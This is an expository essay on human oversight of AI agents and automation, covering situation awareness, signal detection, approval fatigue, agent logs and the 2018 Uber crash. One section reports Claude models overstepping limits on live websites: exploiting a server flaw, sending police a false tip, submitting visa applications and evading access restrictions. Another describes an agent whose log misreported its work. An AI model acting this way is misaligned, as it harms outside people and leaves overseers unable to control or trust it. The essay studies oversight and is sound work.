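A person who supervises an automated controller needs two process models, one of the automation and one of the process it controls. The pilots of the 737 MAX lacked an adequate model of the automation. Tom has a good model of his agent but a poor one of the company's servers. The two models can go out of date separately. A supplier's update changes how the agent behaves, and a colleague who sets up a new copying program changes the effects of the agent's actions. The supplier and the colleague won't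 necessarily think to tell the monitor.

### The STELLA workshop

In March 2017, about twenty people met in New York to compare cases in which large software systems had surprised the engineers who ran them. They came from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, where David Woods and others study how people cope with complex systems. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, describes three cases.

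The first resembles Tom's mistake. Engineers wanted to set up a single test server, but the available version of the web server program Apache did not work with a new application, so they changed the automated installation instructions to force the newest version. They believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. A process that ran every ten minutes found the new instructions and began to update several hundred servers, where the new version failed to start. The engineers also lost some of their monitoring tools, which depended on Apache too. The site stayed up because a few servers happened to have broken update processes and kept running the old version.

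In the second case, a service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software stopped responding. Its engineers suspected a message-handling program that an outside supplier hosted for them. The supplier's control panel showed the program was healthy, and the supplier assured them it was not the problem. The engineers moved to a new copy anyway, and the service recovered.

In the third, a normally reliable system became so slow that simple commands took minutes. A downstream program had stopped processing log messages properly, and the backlog had spread to the main server. An auditing tool on that server recorded every command in the log, so each command the engineers typed to investigate had to wait and slowed the system further.

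The report explains that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see text and graphs on a screen and infer what is happening behind them. Their inferences depend on which parts they work with, so no two engineers have quite the same picture. The software also keeps changing, as often as twenty times a day at one site in the report, so a picture that was right last month may now be wrong. A common reaction among the engineers was "I didn't know that it worked this way".

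SNAFUcatchers sum this up as "Woods' theorem", which holds that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. This is an unproven generalisation from experience, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and sixty can form 1,770. Someone who has to know how components affect one another therefore has far more to learn as the system grows, even if most pairs never interact.

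The faults behind the three cases had been present for weeks or months before a minor event set them off. One participant called such a weakness "dark debt", because it lies in the interactions between parts and nobody can recognise it until something goes wrong. The report identifies the same pattern in ten publicly known failures, including the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital.

The companies chose the three cases themselves, and in all of them the engineers prevented a complete outage. Nobody measured how accurate each person's picture of the system was. The workshop is therefore good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about systems they run every day, but it doesn't establish how often they are. The engineers started with incomplete pictures but tested and revised them quickly, and the report credits their success largely to this. A monitor may likewise gain more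 from knowing how to find out what an agent's output feeds into than from memorising a diagram of those connections.

### What Anthropic's models did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several actions that its staff had not intended. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the actions much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

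In one automated test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips from the public. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

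The test required the model to use live webpages, so it could do this without escaping from anything. Only a list of forbidden actions separated the test from the outside world, and the list did not cover a false witness statement. In Leveson's terms, the process model behind the instructions seems to have included damage to websites but not the people who read what visitors send.

In the earlier break-ins, staff wrongly believed that the test environment was cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of them, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who read the records believing that the simulation was isolated would have thought the model was attacking an imaginary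 company, as the test required.

Knowing that a connection exists is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

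Detection was slow. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic model also submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the first application went unnoticed for about four months.

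The number of records is one reason for such delays. When Anthropic looked for break-ins in July, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, while preparing records for outside investigators, and found a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

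Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the models less likely to work around a restriction when they cannot complete a task. Turning off access is more dependable than changing the training, because it works even if staff fail to predict what a model will do. But tests without live websites may reveal less about how a model behaves on them.

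Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard, software that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. This safeguard would probably not have been enough, because filling in a form on a page that the task had opened doesn't meet any of those conditions.

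The visa applications and the false tip did little damage, largely because of how the receiving organisations worked. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the tip stayed in the spam records. Perrow would call this loose coupling. If the police had used another AI system to read tips and send out officers, the same tip could have done harm within minutes, and someone at Anthropic monitoring the model would have seen the same action.

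### Dividing the knowledge among several people

One person can probably learn everything important about what a simple tool is connected to. A radiologist could list on one page where her tool gets its scans, who sees its scores, what sets off an alert and whom to call about an update. Nobody could do this for an agent that works across a large company's software, so several people each have to know part of it.

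Sharing it creates new gaps. In the hospital example, the supplier knows that the new version gives lower scores, the hospital's IT department knows that the alert is set at 0.7, and the radiologist knows which patients had bleeds. None of them can foresee the missed alerts until they put these facts together. Gaube and colleagues therefore count the channels of communication between the people who oversee a system as part of the oversight.

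Suppose six people divide sixty components equally. Each person's ten components form 45 pairs, so together they cover 270 of the 1,770 possible pairs. The other 1,500, or about 85%, involve components that belong to two different people. An organisation can reduce this problem by giving closely linked components to the same person, but only if it knows about the links, and dark debt consists of links that nobody knows about.

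People who share knowledge also have to coordinate, and they have the least time for it during an emergency. In the cases from the STELLA workshop, one or two people usually noticed the problem first and others soon joined them. Every newcomer needed to hear what had happened and what the team had tried, which took attention away from the repair. Managers wanted to know how bad the problem was and how long it would last, but only the people trying to fix it could tell them.

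Organisations can do some of this work in advance, for example by keeping a list of whom to call about each part of the system. SNAFUcatchers warn that checklists which seem clear in the office can mislead people in a real emergency. They also found that experts may need to stay in regular contact with a system to help immediately when it fails. If an on-call expert last looked at the system six months ago, much of what they know about it may be out of date.

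Coordination is hardest between organisations. The engineers with the failing message program got no useful help from their supplier, and the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's tests online arose between two companies. Lessons from past failures also tend to stay with the team that learned them. One participant joked that his company's library of incident reports was a "write-only memory", because people added to it but nobody read it.

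The alternative is to reduce what the monitor needs to know. If an agent can write only to a copy of the data, and a person has to release the result, the monitor can safely do without knowing much of what lies beyond that point. This restriction makes the agent slower and less useful, and an organisation that has just bought an agent to save time may not accept it. If the organisation keeps the wider access, it can at least make one named person responsible for knowing what the agent is connected to, and require colleagues to tell that person before they connect anything new.

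## Noticing that something has gone wrong

A monitor who understands an AI system and everything it is connected to still has to notice when something goes wrong. Suppose Maya knows that a program copies her agent's settings file to every server, but she accidentally approves a bad change to the file. To prevent an outage, she has to see that the file has changed, realise that the new line will break the live servers, and work out that the program will copy the file in six minutes.

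### Situation awareness

Maya's three steps correspond to the three levels of *situation awareness*, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined them in 1995. The levels are, in order, perceiving the relevant information, comprehending what it means, and projecting what is likely to happen next.

Situation awareness concerns a specific moment, unlike general knowledge of a system. What Maya knows about the copying program may stay true for years, but her belief that she has six minutes left is out of date a minute later. People can have general knowledge of a system and still be wrong about its current state, as the operators at Three Mile Island were about the relief valve. But comprehension and projection depend on general knowledge. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 didn't know about MCAS, so they could not get past the first level.

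Researchers can measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation, ask the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the true situation. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which researchers stopped the simulation six times to ask 38 questions, and participants had to turn away from the displays to answer. Researchers could freeze a coding agent in the same way and ask the developer which file the agent is changing, why, and what it will do next.

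*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 earlier reviews and found more evidence for SAGAT than for any other method. Across 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, SAGAT detected a difference 85.5% of the time. The figure rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Both figures rely on the assumption that the expected differences were real.

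Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier than testing it, but most studies found no significant correlation between scores on the most popular self-rating scale and answers to questions about the situation. Moens and colleagues report one possible explanation, that the ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. Self-ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether a monitor knows what is going on.

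### What monitoring requires

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the monitor detects it, and she interprets it correctly. Each can fail at the hospital whose updated radiology tool no longer raises an alert for some bleeds. If nobody compares the scores with confirmed diagnoses until the end of the quarter, the information is not available in time. If the comparison is one line among forty on a dashboard, the radiologist may not detect it. If she does see that alerts have fallen, she may interpret the drop as a quiet month.

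Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Detailed records and comparisons with an outside benchmark make information available. Clearer screens and prioritized alerts make it easier to detect, but they would not help a hospital that never collected the diagnoses. A definite standard for what counts as a problem and feedback on how past cases turned out make the information easier to interpret.

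### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a monitor with good information often has to judge from uncertain evidence. *Signal detection theory* is a mathematical account of such judgments. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

According to the theory, each output gives the monitor some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty outputs tend to give more evidence than sound ones, but the amounts overlap. For example, a harmless shadow may look more like a bleed than a thin bleed does. The monitor flags an output if the evidence exceeds her *threshold*. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, flagging a sound one is a false alarm, and passing a faulty one is a miss.

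Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs and 1 in 1,000 is faulty. The monitor flags 90% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. She therefore flags 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only 90 of her 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. Most of her flags are wrong, even though she is quite good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, because there are 999 times as many sound outputs.

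The monitor's *sensitivity* is how well she can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever her threshold. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For this monitor, d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.93. She can change her threshold simply by deciding to be more or less suspicious, but to raise her sensitivity she needs better information, more skill or more time. If her sensitivity stays the same, a change of threshold has the following effects:

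| Threshold | Faulty outputs caught, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | about 27,400 | 0.4% |
| Low (the example above) | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| High | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| Very high | 43 | 100 | 30% |

If each flag takes two minutes to check, the monitor in the original example needs about 170 hours to find 90 faults, or a little under two hours per fault. If she lowers her threshold to catch 99, she has to check another 22,400 flags, which takes almost 750 hours, or about 83 hours for each of the nine extra faults. A hospital might spend that long to find bleeds in the brain, but a company looking for spelling mistakes would not. To catch 90 faults with only 90 false alarms, the monitor would need a sensitivity of about 4.4, which she cannot get by moving her threshold.

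People also change their thresholds without meaning to. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets occur in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

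In *Hip fracture or not*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Neither group's ability to tell a fracture from a healthy hip changed. A monitor who rarely sees faults may therefore start to miss more of them, even though she can still recognise them as well as before. Separately, people detect fewer faults the longer they watch.

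### Silent defects

A monitor may have to produce evidence herself before she can judge an agent's finished work. A *silent defect* is an error in finished work that no test, alarm or visible failure reveals. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such defects.

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. Others had not realised that they weren't checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist.

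The main experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, the code contained a silent defect but passed automated checks. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

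The researchers recorded what participants typed, tested and changed, and how long they took. Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 on one task to 9 in 12 on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The experiment has no comparable rate for visible failures because participants could not move on until the checks passed.

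Participants' confidence hardly depended on whether they had found the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they handed over code with a silent defect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

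Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they recognised the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though they presumably spent some of the extra time fixing it. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Neither gaze nor the watch's measurements reliably showed who was overseeing the agent well.

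In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had tried to check the code beyond running the required checks. The billing task shows why this was often not enough. The agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

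In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They relied on the required checks alone in six of these cases, tested for the wrong problem in five, and checked only in a general way in the other 23, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. Of the remaining nine failures, participants produced the evidence but did not recognise what it meant in five, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. Most of the failures were therefore what Gaube and colleagues call failures of availability, and one well-chosen test would often have produced the missing information.

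Choosing that test requires knowledge of programming. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the result is suggestive at best.

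Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so it is hard to tell whether people improved in the second round because they became more sensitive to problems or because they lowered their threshold for suspicion. One participant began to suspect a trap after failing a task, which suggests a lower threshold, but participants' tests also became better targeted, which suggests higher sensitivity.

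The 39% figure may not carry over to ordinary work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people would probably catch a smaller share if defects were rarer. On the other hand, one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and developers may be more careful with code that their customers rely on.

### Showing people an agent's steps

An obvious way to give a monitor more information is to show what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser. Its display lists the agent's plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

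In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a food order when the order contained only two, and the participant believed the log. Participants also found the records long and repetitive.

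The second study compared three shorter summaries:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a written explanation with links to screenshots
- a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in how the agent carried out a step.

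In the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant actions and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this new display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48.

That small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The averages in the paper imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but they also rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

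The new display seemed to save time. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 seconds without it. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The study was too small to establish either effect firmly. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

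The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the specification by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a tick. Someone who read both the log and the tick might think she had checked twice, although both relied on the agent's account.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

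Research on older kinds of automation is somewhat more encouraging. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), showing operators more about how an automated system works tends to improve their situation awareness and performance. But efforts to validate models of transparency remain inconclusive, and some designs add to the operator's mental load. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite many studies in which explanations of an AI system's behaviour failed to improve people's decisions, but also a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that explanations can reduce overreliance.

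These findings are compatible if the benefit of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. A radiology tool that outlines a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to look, so she can judge the scan herself. If the tool only states that it found a pattern typical of bleeding, she has a reason to agree but nothing to check. Much of what an agent writes about its own work has the same problem. The aquarium's price list and the test with an equal charge and refund are more useful because they do not depend on the agent's account.

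A log of actions also leaves out what the agent did not do. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know what the agent had failed to find, which sources it had not consulted, and what it had assumed. A user can read an assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State" in a second and immediately tell whether it is true.

There is reasonable evidence that well-designed explanations and logs can help people find relevant information faster, but only weak evidence that they help people catch more of an agent's errors. They can also make people more confident in wrong answers. The studies on agents have so far been small, and better displays might help more.

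*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers should build interfaces that help people keep or regain situation awareness, including deliberate points of friction. For example, before a developer accepts an agent's work, a coding tool could require her to name one way it could be wrong and run a test that would fail if it were. This would address the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*. However, Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any remedies, and a developer who has to do this fifty times a day might soon name the same fault every time.

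## Sustained attention and over-reliance

A good display doesn't help a monitor who has stopped looking at it. In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators missed more targets the longer they kept watch, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His participants watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

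The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one watches for them. It can happen without any automation. A security guard watching live video of an empty car park may spot an intruder in the first ten minutes but miss an equally visible one two hours later.

Researchers still disagree about why performance declines during a watch. Some blame monotony, while others think sustained concentration wears people out. It is also unclear how much the guard's sensitivity falls and how much his threshold for reporting a signal rises. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped. Even a telephone call during the session improved performance for a while, which suggests people could still see the signal if something roused them.

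### Complacency, bias and habit

A monitor may also stop checking because the machine usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of this problem.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps drift from the set rate often enough to justify hourly checks. A nurse whose pumps have worked perfectly for months checks them every four hours and spends the time saved on other patients. She does this from the start of her shift, so tiredness doesn't explain it, and neither does bad advice from a machine.

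Complacency depends heavily on what else a person has to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and corrected faults. They often failed to notice when the system missed a fault, especially if its reliability had been constant. This problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. A developer who writes code while monitoring an agent is in much the same position as the participants.

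*Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a pharmacist using a prescribing tool for the first time sees it recommend twice the usual dose and enters that dose without opening the patient's chart. She treats the tool's advice as if it were the evidence, even though she has no experience with the tool that could have made her complacent.

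The pharmacist's mistake is an error of commission, because she acted on bad advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, as when a radiologist misses a bleed because her tool did not mark it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias and complacency overlap, because in both people pay too little attention to information that would reveal the machine's mistake.

*Approval fatigue* is the shift from judging each permission request to approving by habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people who must repeatedly click "approve" while a coding agent works. A developer might read the first twenty commands, skim the next twenty, and then press the key whenever the box appears. "Fatigue" is a slightly misleading word for this because it is mostly a habit. The developer does the same the next morning after a good night's sleep, and he would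 do it even if the requests came from a colleague he didn't trust.

All four problems can affect the same person on the same afternoon, but they need different remedies. A break might help the guard but would do nothing for the pharmacist.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check permission requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

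The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
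| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would probably move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 or more requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

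Fatigue during the session also explains little of the overall result. If people had caught 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses. Most testers who failed would presumably have failed early on too. Some may have arrived with a habit of approving, and others may have seen no reason to read the commands.

Figures from ordinary use of Claude Code also suggest that users approve requests out of habit. They reject only 3% of permission requests (7% according to an earlier Anthropic post), but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97% of them. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no when a question seems worth their time, although they may reject a plan just because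 they prefer a different approach.

Many users choose not to see permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### How far the result can be trusted

The testers had nothing at stake. Someone who would never let an agent delete files on his own laptop might reasonably allow it in an environment that exists only for a study. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

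Some evidence suggests that people also approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

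Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in its announcement that the reviewer would become the default. A company that chooses the dangerous commands for the test can make its reviewer look good, even unintentionally, by choosing the kind that the reviewer was built to block. An independent team with its own list might find a smaller gap, but its results would have to be very different to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

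The experiment doesn't measure false alarms either, so a tester could have caught every dangerous command by rejecting every request, without getting any work done. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%) and missed about nine of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

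Those 52 actions are a small sample, and some were actions an employee had rejected, so people do catch some of the subtler dangers. Anthropic's engineers wrote that someone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the reviewer. But the 1,053 sessions suggest that few people work that carefully for long, at least when nothing depends on it.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

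On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automated system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

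| Seconds before impact | The car's automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
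| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had detected her in time, but it discarded her previous locations each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The car did not warn the operator when the delay began. The system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision, not if it could only reduce its severity.

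The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds.

Records showed that the backup driver's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

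The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance decrement fits the evidence less well, because her attention had not slowly faded. More than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. She could also respond to alerts, and about 19 minutes before the crash she took control three seconds after one warned that the system was disengaging. The camera could not record what she believed about the car, and she may have watched her phone out of boredom rather than confidence in the automation.

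Uber had removed two safeguards that might have made up for her inattention. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at below 10 mph in the other three.

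The second safeguard was a second operator. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried one operator to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier by installing a tablet, and gave both jobs to one operator. The NTSB pointed out that this increased the remaining operator's work and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties.

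Uber's supervisors also rarely checked whether operators were paying attention, even though cameras in the cars recorded them. The recordings they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, so it knew about the problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

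The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that they accused her of negligent homicide in September 2020, long after Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The NTSB's timings suggest that she needed to keep watching a car that hardly ever required her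 help, but did not need unusual reflexes. Some commentators have asked whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly.

### Whether a more reliable system makes a worse monitor

The NTSB draws a general lesson from earlier research, that operators are more likely to become complacent and miss a failure as automation gets better. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn from experience how often a check reveals something they need to act on.
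2. As a system becomes more reliable, checks reveal faults less often.
3. The monitor therefore checks less, particularly if she has other work to do.
4. She then catches a smaller share of the faults that remain.

The experiments on complacency support this argument, at least for people with several tasks. The monitor may also get less practice at intervening. But a worse monitor doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and its monitor catches 80, so 20 get through. A new version makes only 10 errors in the same number of outputs, and the monitor, who now pays less attention, catches three. Only seven errors get through, although her detection rate has fallen from 80% to 30%.

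A smaller improvement could let more errors through. If the new version made 50 errors and the monitor caught 30% of them, 35 would get through instead of 20. An organisation can also make things worse by removing other safeguards because it assumes the monitor still catches 80% of errors.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. A monitor who divides her time sensibly among several tasks will look less often at a system that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure because she was rightly looking elsewhere. To show that she was complacent, researchers have to show that she checked less often than an ideal monitor would have, not just that she missed a failure.

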